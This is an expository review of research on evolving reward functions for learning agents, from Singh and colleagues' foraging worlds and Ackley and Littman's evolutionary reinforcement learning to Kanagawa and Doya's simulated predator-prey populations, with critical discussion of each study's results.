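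When the programs received only hunger and thirst, evolution found a better reward than the exhaustive search had with the same inputs, because it could choose values between the points of the grid. Niekum then added the forager's two coordinates. This greatly enlarged the search space, and progress lagged until about the tenth generation, but the final reward was slightly better still. Coordinates may have helped because food and water are always in corners. In further runs, Niekum gave the programs two or four random whole numbers from 0 to 4 as irrelevant inputs. Progress slowed relatively little, so evolution could mostly ignore the irrelevant inputs. This is some evidence that a search can work without a carefully pruned list of features.

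Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010), in *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, suggested that such a search might be especially useful when environments vary from one lifetime to the next, when the world changes during a lifetime, and when lives are short. W. Langdon, who catalogues research on genetic programming, notes that their gains were statistically significant but seemed slight when the world stayed the same, and were larger in changing worlds and short lives. This agrees with the theory, since an agent with ample time in a stable world needs less help from its reward. In a short 2011 paper, Niekum, Spector and Barto likewise claimed an advantage only for some problem domains.

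### Evolved rewards in Pong

*Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* moved the search to the video game Pong, where the learner was a neural network that saw only the screen's pixels. The researchers divided the screen into three regions: behind the opponent's paddle, between the paddles, and behind the learner's own paddle. Each reward function assigned each region a reward of 0 or 1, which the learner received for every time step the ball spent there. A three-digit code lists these rewards in order, so 100 means the learner is rewarded only while the ball is behind the opponent's paddle, just after the learner has won a point.

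Three fitness functions measured points won, points lost and rally length. The algorithm began with three random reward functions and trained a network on each. After every million training steps, it tested the networks for 100,000 steps, removed the worst reward function for each goal and added two new ones. The reward functions finally selected were 100 for winning, 000 for losing and 110 for long rallies.

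Only eight such reward functions exist and the algorithm tried them all, so this was hardly a test of evolution. The reward for winning was unsurprising. Averaged over eight tests, the agent won 337 points with it, compared with 361 with an ordinary reward of 1 for each point scored and 64 with random play. The agent progressed more steadily with the reward for winning, perhaps because it received that reward on more time steps. For long rallies, 110 and the more obvious 010 were practically tied, at 187.3 steps per point each.

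When fitness measured losing, an agent with the reward 000 scored well even though it never received any reward and so learned nothing useful, because an untrained paddle loses almost every point. Several other rewards that the network failed to learn from did equally well. High fitness therefore does not prove that an agent has a drive towards whatever the fitness function measures.

### Altruism among learners

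Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, studied social dilemmas, in which an individual can gain by acting selfishly but everyone does better if all cooperate. Each agent's reward was its payoff from the game plus an extra term. Evolution set this term, which stayed fixed while the agents played and learned (Wang and colleagues, 2018 version of the paper).

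Evolutionary theory predicts that altruistic rewards will not spread if agents meet partners at random. Helping lowers an altruist's own fitness, while a selfish partner benefits and leaves more offspring. Wang and colleagues therefore built agents from separate modules, so that selection could act at more than one level, and structured selection to favour cooperation. In two test environments, the agents evolved inborn tendencies to cooperate.

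The experiment shows that selection can produce a reward for behaviour that disadvantages the individual. But the outcome depends on how the researchers set up selection, so it does not show that evolution would produce concern for others under all conditions.

### A reward that changes with age

In all these experiments, the inherited reward function stays the same from birth to death. *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba, 2026) instead evolved a schedule that changes the reward during training. The study used two grid puzzles. In DoorKey, the agent finds a key, unlocks a door and walks to a target. In KeyCorridor, it searches connected rooms for a key and then fetches a ball from behind a locked door.

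Solving a puzzle earns between 0.1 and 1, with more for a faster solution. Three small bonuses add to this task reward at every step:

- Agency pays 1 whenever the agent's action changes its position, its direction or what it is carrying.
- Novelty pays 1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has visited its current state.
- Reactivity pays more the closer the agent is to the goal.

The schedule sets a weight for each bonus at five points in training and interpolates linearly between them, for 15 numbers in all. A fixed factor of 0.003 keeps the bonuses small. Four standard evolutionary algorithms searched for the best schedule, with an initial population of 12 candidates and up to 15 generations. Each candidate schedule was used to train an agent from scratch, and its fitness was the agent's average task reward over 50 test episodes.

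During the search, all agents started from the same random seed, the number that determines a run's chance events. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba then retrained agents with each winning schedule on ten seeds and compared them with four baselines. One used only the task reward, and one weighted the three bonuses equally throughout. Another followed an order borrowed from human development, from agency in newborns through novelty in infants to reactivity in adolescents. The last reversed that order. The mean task rewards were:

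| Reward during training | DoorKey | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved by L-SHADE | 0.744 | 0.266 |
| Evolved by DE | 0.730 | 0.266 |
| Evolved by CMA-ES | 0.714 | 0.902 |
| Evolved by xNES | 0.672 | 0.755 |
| Task reward only | 0.668 | 0.871 |
| Equal weights | 0 | 0 |
| Developmental order | 0 | 0 |
| Reversed order | 0 | 0.628 |

On DoorKey, the best evolved schedule improved on the task reward alone by about 11%. With ten runs each, this difference is only about one and a half times its standard error, so chance could explain it. The paper omits significance tests for this reason. On KeyCorridor, three of the four evolved schedules did worse than the task reward alone, and two of them scored zero on seven of the ten seeds. They had probably adapted to the single seed used in the search. Later rounds of mutation and selection on KeyCorridor also never improved on the best fitness in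 the initial population.

All the evolved schedules began with novelty as the largest bonus, and none followed the developmental order. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba suggests that simulated evolution may favour a different sequence from biological evolution, but cautions that the result may be specific to these tasks and bonuses. An infant has to discover what its limbs can do, whereas these agents begin with working commands for moving, so a reward for agency may be less useful to them.

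The failure of equal weights also does not show that the reward must change with age, because the size of those weights was not evolved and may have been too large. The bonuses arrive at every step, so if the weights are too large, the agent can get more reward by wandering than by finishing, just as too large a bonus trapped the agent in the three-cell corridor. A fairer test would evolve three constant weights and compare them with the evolved schedule.

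### What the experimenters supplied

The boxes and foraging experiments show that rewarding something with no fitness value of its own can raise fitness, sometimes by a large factor. This runs against a rule that Singh and colleagues quote from the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, that designers should use reward to specify what an agent should achieve, not how. Singh and colleagues still think this is good advice for people who write rewards by hand, since agents often learn to collect a reward for a subgoal and never reach the goal itself. An extensive search can avoid this problem because it scores whole lifetimes and rejects rewards that lead to such behaviour.

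The experiments provide much weaker evidence about where drives come from. Singh and colleagues included the status of the boxes among the features to make a reward for playing with them possible. They chose the recency term because they expected persistent exploration to help. The search only set the numbers, as in the dark-room world. Niekum's programs could combine their inputs more freely, but a person still supplied the list of inputs. In some newer systems, such as *R^2E* (2026), a language model writes the candidate rewards.

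People also wrote the fitness function in every experiment. Singh and colleagues counted meals, and remark that they could equally have counted births. Had they counted opened boxes, the same search would have found a reward that made the agent open boxes and neglect its food. The evolved drive therefore still depends on a human choice, but people now choose how to score the agent's lifetime instead of writing its reward directly.

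### Do intrinsic and extrinsic reward differ only in degree?

Psychologists call motivation extrinsic when it comes from a specific rewarding outcome, such as food, and intrinsic when an activity is rewarding in itself, as play and exploration are. Singh and colleagues conclude that no sharp computational feature separates the two. In their view, rewarded behaviours vary in how directly they contribute to evolutionary success. Eating contributes quite directly and childhood play only remotely, but both only predict success. Even sex, they point out, only predicts the survival of an animal's genes, so in a strict sense all primary reward is intrinsic.

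The boxes experiment supports part of this claim. One search over one set of numbers produced both the reward for eating and the reward for opening boxes, and the learner treated them identically. The benefit of opening a box came one step later when food was always present, but could come thousands of steps later in the step condition. The search produced a reward for opening boxes in both conditions, and nothing in the reward function marks the point at which a useful action became play.

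The labels in Singh and colleagues' 2009 paper fit less well with the claim that a reward is more intrinsic when the rewarded behavior leads less directly to fitness. They call the forager's reward for relieving thirst extrinsic and its reward for opening boxes intrinsic. Neither drinking nor opening a box adds to fitness in itself. Opening a box that contains food leads to a meal on the next step, whereas after drinking, the forager has to walk from the water to the food before it can eat. By directness, drinking should be the more intrinsic of the two. The labels seem to follow the ordinary distinction between bodily needs and play instead, so directness cannot be all that psychologists mean by "intrinsic".

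Rewards might also be divided by what they depend on. A reward for food requires a particular outcome, while the recency term rewards any action the agent has neglected. The recency term depends on the agent's record of its own behaviour and never runs out, much as White observed that no final act satisfies curiosity. Singh and colleagues reply that hunger also depends on the agent's internal state. They explain that typical intrinsic rewards depend on internal state because an agent's internal workings stay the same across environments, which makes them a reliable basis for an inherited reward. But hunger tracks a condition that eating ends, and the recency term tracks no such condition, so the two reward functions differ in kind even if one search can produce both.

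This line does not match the psychologists' distinction either, because the reward for opening boxes depends on the state of an object but motivates what looks like play. The experiments therefore support a narrower conclusion than Singh and colleagues draw. Intrinsic and extrinsic rewards can have the same origin and work through the same learning algorithm, and how closely they are tied to fitness varies continuously. A search that scores rewards only by fitness cannot show whether they also differ in content.

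## Ackley and Littman's simulated world and its 2026 re-implementation

David Ackley and Michael Littman, researchers at the telephone laboratory Bellcore, built a simulated world with no explicit fitness function almost two decades before the experiments of Singh and colleagues. They described it in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (1991). Agents that found food and escaped predators could reproduce, and the others died. The journalist Kevin Kelly writes in *Out of Control* that Ackley chose death as the teacher for a learning system because he wanted the least informative one he could find.

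An agent that learns during its life needs more frequent feedback. Its senses supply plenty of information, but Nolfi and Floreano (1999) point out in *Learning and Evolution* that this information is only a very indirect measure of how well the agent is doing. They cite Ackley and Littman's work as an example of how evolution can produce agents that generate their own reinforcement signal from sensory information.

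### An inherited evaluation and a learned policy

Each agent has two small neural networks, which receive the same information about its surroundings and its own condition. The evaluation network outputs a single number for how good the situation is. The action network outputs two bits, which code for a move north, south, east or west. The agent inherits the starting weights of both networks. Learning changes the action weights during its life, but the evaluation weights stay fixed. Ackley and Littman called this combination evolutionary reinforcement learning, a name other researchers have since applied to a much wider range of methods.

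According to Mitchell's *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms*, the genome encodes 84 weights in four bits each, or 336 bits in total. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo rebuilt the world in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and gave each network 28 inputs. Of these, 24 measure how close the nearest object of each of six types is in each of the four directions. The other four are the agent's health, its energy, whether it is in a tree, and a constant. One evaluation output and two action outputs, each connected to all 28 inputs, account for the 84 weights.

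At each time step, the agent does the following:

1. It evaluates its new situation x′ and subtracts its evaluation of the previous situation x. The difference, r = E(x′) − E(x), is the learning signal.
2. If r is positive, it adjusts its action network to make the move it has just taken more likely in situations like x. If r is negative, it makes that move less likely.
3. It uses the adjusted action network to choose its next move.

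Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo write the adjustment as

Δθ = α × sign(r) × ∇ ln π(a | x)

Here θ is the set of weights in the action network, α is the learning rate, and π(a | x) is the probability of taking move a in situation x. The gradient ∇ gives the direction of weight change that makes the move more likely. Because the formula uses only the sign of r, a large improvement and a tiny one have the same effect.

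After an improvement or a setback, the agent repeats the adjustment up to 20 times. It stops early if its action network, sampled again, produces the same move after an improvement or a different move after a setback. This learning does not change the genome, so offspring inherit the weights their parent was born with, apart from mutations and any mixing with a second parent's genes.

Useful goals depend on a combination of weights. For example, an agent may inherit a positive evaluation weight for plants to the north. In the rebuilt world, the input for such a plant is 0.5 when it is four squares away and rises to 1 when it is on the next square, so each step north improves the evaluation and strengthens the tendency to approach. But when the agent eats the plant, the plant disappears from view and this part of the evaluation drops to zero. Unless the agent also places enough value on having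 energy, it learns to approach food and then not to eat it.

The evaluation network acts as a value function because it rates states, but the agent inherits it instead of learning it. The reward is the change in this inherited value. It has the same form as a potential-based shaping reward with a discount factor of 1, except that it doesn't supplement another reward. Like the short-sighted agent in the three-cell corridor, the agent learns only from the immediate change, so it can learn a route to food only if its evaluation tends to rise along the way.

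### Learning and evolution, together and apart

The world is a grid that contains plants, trees, walls and carnivores as well as the learning agents. Ackley and Littman published few of their settings, so these numbers come from the 2026 re-implementation. The grid measures 100 by 100 squares, and agents can see four squares in each direction. A move uses 0.3 units of energy out of a maximum of 100, so a fully fed agent can make about 333 moves before it starves. Eating a plant restores an agent's energy to the maximum, and eating a corpse restores 50 units. An agent with at least 60 units can reproduce, which uses 50. Carnivores can see six squares and chase nearby agents. A carnivore attack or a collision with a wall removes a tenth of an agent's full health. An agent in a tree is invisible to carnivores but cannot move until it climbs down.

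Ackley and Littman compared five strategies by how long populations survived. One combined evolution with learning, one used only evolution, and one used only learning. In the fourth, agents kept fixed random weights, and in the fifth, they ignored their senses and moved at random. Ackley and Littman ran each strategy 100 times, ending a run when the population died out or reached a million time steps.

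Populations with both evolution and learning survived longest, but those with learning alone did almost as well. Evolution alone was little better than fixed random weights, and both did much worse than moving at random. About 60% of the populations that only evolved were extinct by step 1,500, possibly because an untrained network tends to repeat the same move and may keep walking into a wall, whereas an agent that moves at random soon turns away.

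Ackley and Littman suggested that chance produces good evaluations more easily than good actions. A rough count of weights supports this. The evaluation network needs four positive weights to value plants in every direction, and if the signs are random, one network in 16 has them. The action network needs the correct sign on eight weights to walk the agent towards plants, because each of the four directions involves two output bits, and only one network in 256 has all eight. In a population with random weights, a few agents are therefore likely to have useful goals, and learning can find the actions to match. Samuelson and Swinkels make a similar argument about human tastes and inborn knowledge.

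Learning might also help simply because an agent that changes its behaviour at all is less likely to stay stuck against a wall, even if its evaluation is useless. Adding a group of agents whose learning signal had a random sign would distinguish between the two explanations.

A population's survival is also an indirect measure of how well its individuals do. Kelly reports that Ackley edited the genes of some successful evolved agents so that they could use resources they had neglected. The edited agents did better individually than any before them, but their populations were always smaller than the evolved ones, and Ackley doubted that they would last more than 300 generations. Kelly does not give the number of runs, so this is only an anecdote, but it illustrates the general problem that selection favours genes that spread within a population, whether or not they help the population last.

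### How learned behaviour became inborn

Ackley and Littman kept one successful population running for almost nine million time steps to see whether its adaptation would last. They wanted to know when survival depended on the inherited evaluation and when it depended on inherited actions. (Mitchell gives the run's length in generations, although she dates events within it in time steps.)

Ackley and Littman borrowed a method from biology. Mutations occur equally often in all genes, but if a gene matters for survival, individuals with harmful mutations in it tend to die, so the gene changes slowly across the population. Ackley and Littman compared how quickly genes for evaluating food and genes for acting on it changed. They also added genes with no function to measure how quickly genes change without selection.

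The genes with no function changed fastest, as expected. During the first 600,000 steps, the evaluation genes changed most slowly. After that, the action genes changed most slowly and the evaluation genes varied more. Ackley and Littman concluded that early agents had to learn to approach food, so they needed to value being near it. Later agents were born with a tendency to approach food, so they depended less on valuing it.

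They interpreted this change as a case of the Baldwin effect, named after J. M. Baldwin, who described it in 1896. First, individuals that can learn a useful behaviour survive and have more offspring. If the environment stays the same for long enough, mutations may then produce the same behaviour without learning. These mutations spread because inborn behaviour works from birth, while learning takes time and can go wrong. The process doesn't require the inheritance of acquired traits, since learning doesn't change an individual's genes.

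Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, had already demonstrated the effect in a much simpler model. Their individuals had 20 connections, and only one of the 1,048,576 possible settings was useful. Each gene either fixed a connection as present or absent, or left it open for the individual to guess at random. On average, half the genes in the first generation were open and a quarter were wrong, so about three in every 1,000 individuals had no wrong connections and could in principle find the answer. An individual with ten correct connections and ten open ones had about a 62% chance of guessing the rest within its 1,000 attempts. Individuals that found the answer sooner had more offspring, so the number of correct fixed connections rose, whereas average fitness never improved without learning.

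Mitchell finds Ackley and Littman's result more convincing because their genes encode network weights, and behaviour emerges only when the networks operate in a world. But learning in this model changes the same weights that mutation does. If learning finds a good set of action weights, mutation can reach a similar set within the limits of the four-bit code. Nolfi and Floreano describe experiments by Mayley in which learned traits became inborn more readily when learning and evolution searched similar spaces, as they do here, and when learning carried a fitness penalty. Animals' genes, unlike those in the model, do not list the strengths of neural connections. Downing, in *Computational Explorations of the Baldwin Effect*, considers the second stage of the effect difficult to reconcile with control by neural networks.

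The gene measurements are also indirect evidence, because they show which genes selection preserved but not how newborn agents behaved. Mitchell and Forrest (1993) noted in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life* that nobody had fully analysed the effect or determined its strength. The result comes from a single population, so it shows that such a change can happen but not how often it does.

### Shielding

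Selection preserves good evaluation networks less strongly once agents are born with good behaviour. Ackley and Littman called it "shielding" when a well-adapted inborn action network protects a badly adapted evaluation network from selection. For example, an agent might inherit both a strong tendency to walk towards plants and an evaluation network that rates being near plants as bad, and it can pass on both as long as it keeps eating.

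This protection is limited because the evaluation network continues to train the action network. Each step towards a plant lowers the agent's evaluation, which weakens its tendency to approach. The learning formula may explain why the useful habit can still survive for a long time. If an output unit produces a particular bit with probability p, each adjustment to a weight is proportional to 1 − p. An adjustment at p = 0.99 is only one-fiftieth as large as at p = 0.5, so agents are slow to unlearn strong inborn habits, even with 20 rehearsals.

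The damage could still build up over a long life, and Kelly reports that successful agents lived for about 25,000 steps. But if an agent reproduces before its feeding habits deteriorate, selection does little to remove the faulty evaluation.

Under shielding, the evaluation network still influences the agent but does not explain its success, and may even make the agent worse at surviving as it gets older. The plant-eating agent seeks plants, but someone who read only its evaluation weights would conclude that it avoids them. Its useful drive towards food is in the action network, although the evaluation network was designed to hold its goals. An evolved evaluation network is therefore not necessarily a good guide to what the agent does or to what helped its ancestors survive.

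Switching off learning would be one way to check whether an evaluation is still useful. Older agents would then find less food if the evaluation had been helping them, and more if it had been misleading them.

The theory of optimal rewards allows this outcome because the best reward depends on the agent, and each agent here includes its inborn action weights. As those weights improve, the fitness difference between good and bad evaluations shrinks, so the evaluation can drift, like the bonus in the three-cell corridor.

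Shielding can also leave a population vulnerable when conditions change. If the inborn behaviour stops working, agents have to learn a replacement, and those with a bad evaluation learn the wrong thing. Ackley and Littman's population eventually died out, but one extinction is not enough to show whether faulty evaluations caused it. This kind of shielding requires inherited behaviour, so it cannot occur in later populations such as Kanagawa and Doya's, where newborns inherit reward weights but no policy.

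### The 2026 re-implementation

Ackley and Littman did not publish their code or learning rates, and they reported no statistical tests. In January 2026 Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo released a fully specified, open-source version of the world. They ran 4,000 trials of each strategy, using the same starting conditions across strategies, and stopped each trial when all its agents had died or after 2,000 steps.

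They also introduced agents controlled by an ordered list of two rules, each with a condition and a set of preferences among the four moves. Each condition applies with some probability. If these probabilities are g₁ and g₂, the first rule controls the move with probability g₁ and the second with probability (1 − g₁)g₂. Learning can gradually adjust both the conditions and the preferences. The evaluation network has a similar structure, with a number in place of each set of preferences.

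| Strategy | Mean survival in steps | Trials that reached 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based, learning and evolution | 1,277 | 902 |
| Rule-based, learning only | 1,149 | 551 |
| Neural, learning and evolution | 1,075 | 479 |
| Neural, learning only | 1,015 | 347 |
| Rule-based, evolution only | 1,013 | 254 |
| Neural, fixed random weights | 905 | 133 |
| Random walking | 864 | 132 |
| Neural, evolution only | 837 | 92 |

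A trial that reached the cap counts as 2,000 steps, even if its population would have lasted longer. The averages therefore understate survival time, particularly for the more successful strategies.

The 2026 neural results mostly agree with those from 1991. Learning and evolution together did best, learning alone came fairly close, and evolution alone did worse than random walking. Unlike in 1991, fixed random weights did slightly better than random walking. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo had to choose some settings themselves, which may explain this difference.

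Evolution increased the average survival of neural agents that learned by 61 steps (95% confidence interval roughly 40 to 81), but reduced it by 69 steps for neural agents that did not learn. This fits Ackley and Littman's view that evolution has trouble finding good actions directly, though that view does not explain why evolution made survival worse. Perhaps the descendants of a few early breeders replaced a more varied population before selection had time to improve their behaviour.

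Either the inherited evaluation weights or the inherited initial action weights could have produced the gain of 61 steps, so it does not measure the contribution of an evolved evaluation alone. Births may also have contributed. Mitchell describes the learning-only populations of 1991 as having no reproduction. If so, they could last only as long as their longest-lived founder. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo write that their version had no "evolutionary inheritance", but do not specify whether its agents had offspring. A better test would let all agents reproduce and compare newborns that inherit only the evaluation weights, only the action weights, both or neither.

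The rule-based agents that learned and evolved survived 202 steps longer than their neural counterparts. Rule-based agents that only learned still survived 74 steps longer than neural agents that did both. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo conclude that a better way of representing behaviour can help more than adding evolution. This may be true only of short runs, which give selection little time to work. The comparison also doesn't isolate the form of the policy, because the rule-based agents have a different kind of evaluation network and choose directly among four moves instead of combining two bits.

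The cap makes the 2026 trials too short to test the long-run effects. In the 1991 case study, the action genes became more stable than the evaluation genes only after 600,000 steps, 300 times the length of the longest 2026 trial. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo propose longer simulations to test whether the Baldwin effect and shielding also occur in rule-based agents.

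## Simulated populations in which births and deaths select the rewards

In Ackley and Littman's world, newborns inherited both a starting policy and a reward function, so a genetic advantage could come from either. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death*, Kanagawa and Doya (2024) removed this ambiguity by giving newborns no inherited starting policy, so any genetic advantage must come from the reward function.

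The program never scores or ranks the agents. *Habitats* (Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama, 2026), by contrast, describes a system in which a written rule picks the survivors, although the reward programs evolve without a set task. *Alife Model of Evolutionary Emergence of Purposeful Adaptive Behavior* (Burtsev, Red’ko and Gusarev) describes an earlier simulation that evolved a population of simple agents with two needs, energy and reproduction, and a separate motivation for each.

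### An energy budget

Kanagawa and Doya's agents are discs in a walled, two-dimensional field of 480 by 360 units, which holds up to 100 pieces of food. An agent moves by pushing with the left and right sides of its body. It senses the nearest objects within a 120-degree arc in front of it and eats by touching food with its front. Each piece of food adds 1 unit of energy. Staying alive uses 0.001 units per time step, and moving can triple this, so a resting agent would have to eat once every 1,000 steps, and an active one about twice as often or more.

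An agent's probability of giving birth rises with its energy, up to a maximum of 4 in 10,000 per step. Its probability of dying falls with its energy and rises exponentially with its age. A parent gives its child 40% of its energy, and the child appears nearby if there is room. A reward function therefore tends to spread if agents that learn from it keep their energy high.

The reward has two terms:

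reward = w_food × items eaten + 0.01 × w_act × motor output

Each agent inherits the weights w_food and w_act from its single parent. Random mutation changes both, usually by a tiny amount but occasionally by a lot. The founders' weights are close to zero. An agent can observe its own energy, but energy does not appear in the reward formula, so an agent receives no penalty for being close to starvation.

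Each agent is born with a randomly initialised neural network and updates it every 1,024 steps with proximal policy optimisation, a standard learning algorithm. The average agent in the main experiment lived for 6,310 steps, long enough for only six updates. Agents that became parents usually lived much longer. Lineages passed through 300 to 400 generations in about ten million steps, so the average parent was roughly 26,000 to 34,000 steps old when it gave birth.

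### Food, movement and poison

Kanagawa and Doya first tested mutation without selection. The weights stayed near zero for a while and then drifted towards all four corners of the permitted range, so every combination of signs was equally likely. In the five runs with selection, births and deaths were enough to produce a reward for eating. Among the last 5,000 agents of each run, w_food was almost always positive, and usually above 4. Drift alone would make it positive in all five runs only about once in 32 attempts, and five further runs in a larger field gave the same result.

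The reward for movement was less consistent. Kanagawa and Doya expected it to become negative because moving uses energy, but it was slightly negative in three runs and strongly positive in the other two. They suspect that a reward for moving helps newborns, which have to explore before they have eaten anything, but hinders adults that already know how to forage. The short average life supports the explanation for newborns, since an agent with only six updates has little time to learn that moving leads to food.

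A strongly positive movement weight can easily provide most of an agent's reward. Agents in the main experiment ate about once every 1,000 steps, so a food weight of 5 gave them an average of 0.005 per step. Even if motor output ran only from 0 to 1, a movement weight of 1 would give up to 0.01 per step. Such an agent can still feed itself, because moving towards food earns the same movement reward as moving in any other direction, and eating adds to it.

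This liking for movement also depended on how much energy movement used. Kanagawa and Doya chose the rates of energy use after testing which ones drove populations extinct, with ten runs of about a million steps for each setting. At the chosen rates, no population died out. When they raised the energy used for movement by half, five of the ten populations died out, and when they doubled it, all ten did. The experiment does not show whether a strong reward for movement could persist where movement uses a lot of energy.

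The layout of the food also affected which rewards evolved. In one version, food appeared around a centre that moved from corner to corner each time the agents ate 1,000 pieces. Agents lived about as long as in the main experiment, but the movement weight was mostly negative in all five runs.

Rewards evolved little where food was easy to find. In a smaller field with the same food supply, agents lived for an average of about 121,000 steps. Their reward weight for food was slightly positive but rarely large, and their weight for movement showed no clear trend. The rewards also barely evolved when food always appeared around the middle of the field. Kanagawa and Doya conclude that plentiful food weakens selection.

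Long lives may be part of the explanation. In a stable population, the number of births per step is roughly the population size divided by the average lifespan. With 140 agents, the main experiment would have had about 230,000 births. The small field, which held at most 200 agents, would have had about 17,000. Fewer births would have produced far fewer mutations, so the weights there might have stayed near zero even if selection on each birth had been just as strong. Comparing the worlds after equal numbers of births would separate the two explanations.

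In other runs, Kanagawa and Doya added a second kind of food with its own reward weight. When this food provided only 0.2 units of energy, its weight ranged from negative to positive. A negative weight may have helped agents concentrate on better food. When the second food was poisonous, its weight became positive in most runs, even though eating it reduced an agent's energy by about half a unit (Kanagawa and Doya give both 0.4 and 0.6).

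An agent that liked poison could still gain most of the available energy without learning to tell poison from food. The field held up to 120 pieces of normal food and 40 of poison, so an agent that ate both indiscriminately would, for every four pieces, gain 3 units from the food and lose about half a unit from the poison. Losing energy also could not teach the agent to avoid poison, because its reward did not depend on energy. Only a change in the inherited weight could make poison unpleasant.

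Evolved rewards can therefore misrepresent what is good for an agent. Batali and Grundy (1996) found the same in earlier simulations, reported in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*. They argue that an animal can learn useful behaviour only if it has an inborn way to evaluate its actions, and that this "motivation system" must evolve along with the behaviours it evaluates. In some of their populations, the motivation systems became accurate enough for learning to improve the agents' fitness. These systems also contained systematic distortions, which often made behaviour more adaptive.

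The theory of optimal rewards predicts such helpful distortions. A distortion can also persist because it does little harm, like the larger bonuses in the three-cell corridor. The liking for poison could be of either kind. One test would be to give some agents a negative weight for poison and see whether they leave more offspring.

### Fear of predators

For their predator study, Kanagawa and Doya added a second species and reward weights for seeing prey and predators. A predator eats prey by touching it with its mouth, and gains 60% of the prey's stored energy. A kill usually yields 6 to 10 units of energy, and a predator needs about 240 units before it is likely to reproduce, so it needs at least 24 kills. In about ten million steps, the prey went through 473 to 501 generations and the predators only 47 to 59, so the predators' rewards had far less opportunity to evolve.

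In the default setting, both species evolved a positive reward for eating in all five runs. In three runs, most prey also evolved fear, a negative reward for seeing predators. In the other two, most prey evolved both a positive reward for seeing predators and a strongly positive reward for seeing other prey. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that living in groups protected these prey well enough that individuals did not need to avoid predators.

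They looked for evidence in one run where the prey's family tree split into two branches after about five million steps. Prey in one branch mostly had a positive weight for predators and lived in larger groups. Prey in the other tended to have negative weights for both predators and other prey, were more often alone, and turned more sharply when a predator was close. This second branch became the larger one between eight and nine million steps. Prey populations rise and fall over roughly a million steps, so a run of ten million is too short to show whether that lead would have lasted. Prey with both kinds of reward coexisted in all five runs.

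Kanagawa and Doya measured avoidance by how the prey turned, using the difference between the forces on the two sides of the body. This shows that the two branches learned different reactions, but not how far the fearful prey fled. A prey animal senses predators only in front of it, so it can end the penalty for seeing one just by turning its back.

Kanagawa and Doya then varied the width of the predators' mouths, from 40 to 80 degrees, and the food supply. In a final experiment, they replaced the predators with fixed pits that took 10 units of energy from any agent that touched them. They excluded runs in which a population died out and added new runs until they had five for each setting.

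| Setting | Runs kept | Average prey | Average predators | Prey's reward for seeing the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small mouths | 5 of 5 | 398 | 23.5 | Weaker fear |
| Default | 5 of 5 | 349 | 23.1 | Fear in most prey in three runs |
| Large mouths | 5 of 6 | 331 | 22.2 | Strongest fear |
| Less food | 5 of 6 | 375 | 18.5 | Similar to default |
| More food | 5 of 13 | 342 | 25.4 | Mostly positive |
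| Pits, no predators | 5 of 7 | 424 | – | Positive in all five runs |

Larger predator mouths strengthened the prey's fear of predators and their attraction to other prey. This is good evidence that better hunters select for stronger fear, because the number of predators hardly changed. The food experiments fit this explanation less well. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that fear did not increase when food was scarce because there were fewer predators. By that reasoning, fear should have been stronger when food was plentiful and predators were most numerous, but most of the prey in that setting had a positive reward for seeing predators. The five runs kept from that setting may also be unusual, because eight others ended in extinction.

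In most of the large-mouth runs, predators evolved a negative reward for eating prey. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that this restraint kept the predators from exhausting their food supply. But a greedier predator can usually leave more offspring before the prey run out, so selection within the population should work against restraint. In the one large-mouth run they left out, the predators had strongly positive rewards for eating and seeing prey just before the prey population crashed and the predators starved. If greedy populations tend to die out, leaving out extinct runs will make restraint look more common than it is.

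### Why pits became attractive

Kanagawa and Doya used the pits to test whether any source of harm would produce fear. In every run they kept, the agents evolved a positive reward for being close to pits. Food appeared at random across the field, but much of it collected around the pits, probably because agents ate it less often there. An agent that approached the pits could therefore find more food. Many agents died near the pits, but an agent with plenty of energy could survive three or four collisions.

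The reward formula had one weight for closeness to a pit and none for touching one or losing energy. Selection could therefore make the whole area around a pit attractive or unpleasant, but it could not make the food there attractive and touching the pit painful. With a separate weight for energy loss, agents might have learned to feed near pits without falling in.

Kanagawa and Doya conclude that fear evolved because predators hunt, kill and multiply. The pits differ from predators in all three respects, and they also attracted food, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered. Testing pits that killed on contact, or that moved at random, would help to separate the effects of these differences.

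### Rewards that parents revise

In Kanagawa and Doya's worlds, an agent's experience does not affect the reward it passes on. Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, tested a method in which it does. His simulated animals, called Ents, live for up to about 200 seconds of simulated time in a three-dimensional world, where they eat plants, mate by touching and can collect coins. Their reward is a weighted sum of seven terms, for food, offspring, pain and four kinds of goods that they can hold or exchange. Bailey chose the terms and their initial weights by hand, and the weight for pain never changes.

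Each Ent inherits from its mother the weights and the amount of each kind of reward an Ent can expect to have collected by a given age. When an Ent becomes a mother, the algorithm compares these expected amounts with what it has collected. If it has collected more from coins than expected, for example, the weight for coins and the expected amount both rise by a fixed step. If it has collected less, both fall. The child inherits the revised values, so this is inheritance of acquired traits, unlike the Baldwin effect.

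On its own, the rule would tend to amplify whatever Ents already do, because collecting more coins than expected leads to a larger reward for coins. But only mothers pass on revised weights, so if Ents that waste time on coins starve or fail to mate, most revisions come from Ents that collected fewer coins.

Bailey tested this by making coins both useless and increasingly common. The Ents had already learned to collect coins, for a reward of 0.3 each. A constant supply of up to 30 coins every ten seconds did no harm, but 50 or more always destroyed the population, because the Ents spent too little time eating and mating. In the main test, the supply rose steadily from 10 to well past this lethal level. The number of surviving populations depended on what could change:

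| What could change | Slower rise in coins | Faster rise in coins |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Inherited body traits | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Policy | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Policy and body traits | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Policy and reward | 8 of 10 | 10 of 12 |
| Policy, reward and body traits | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

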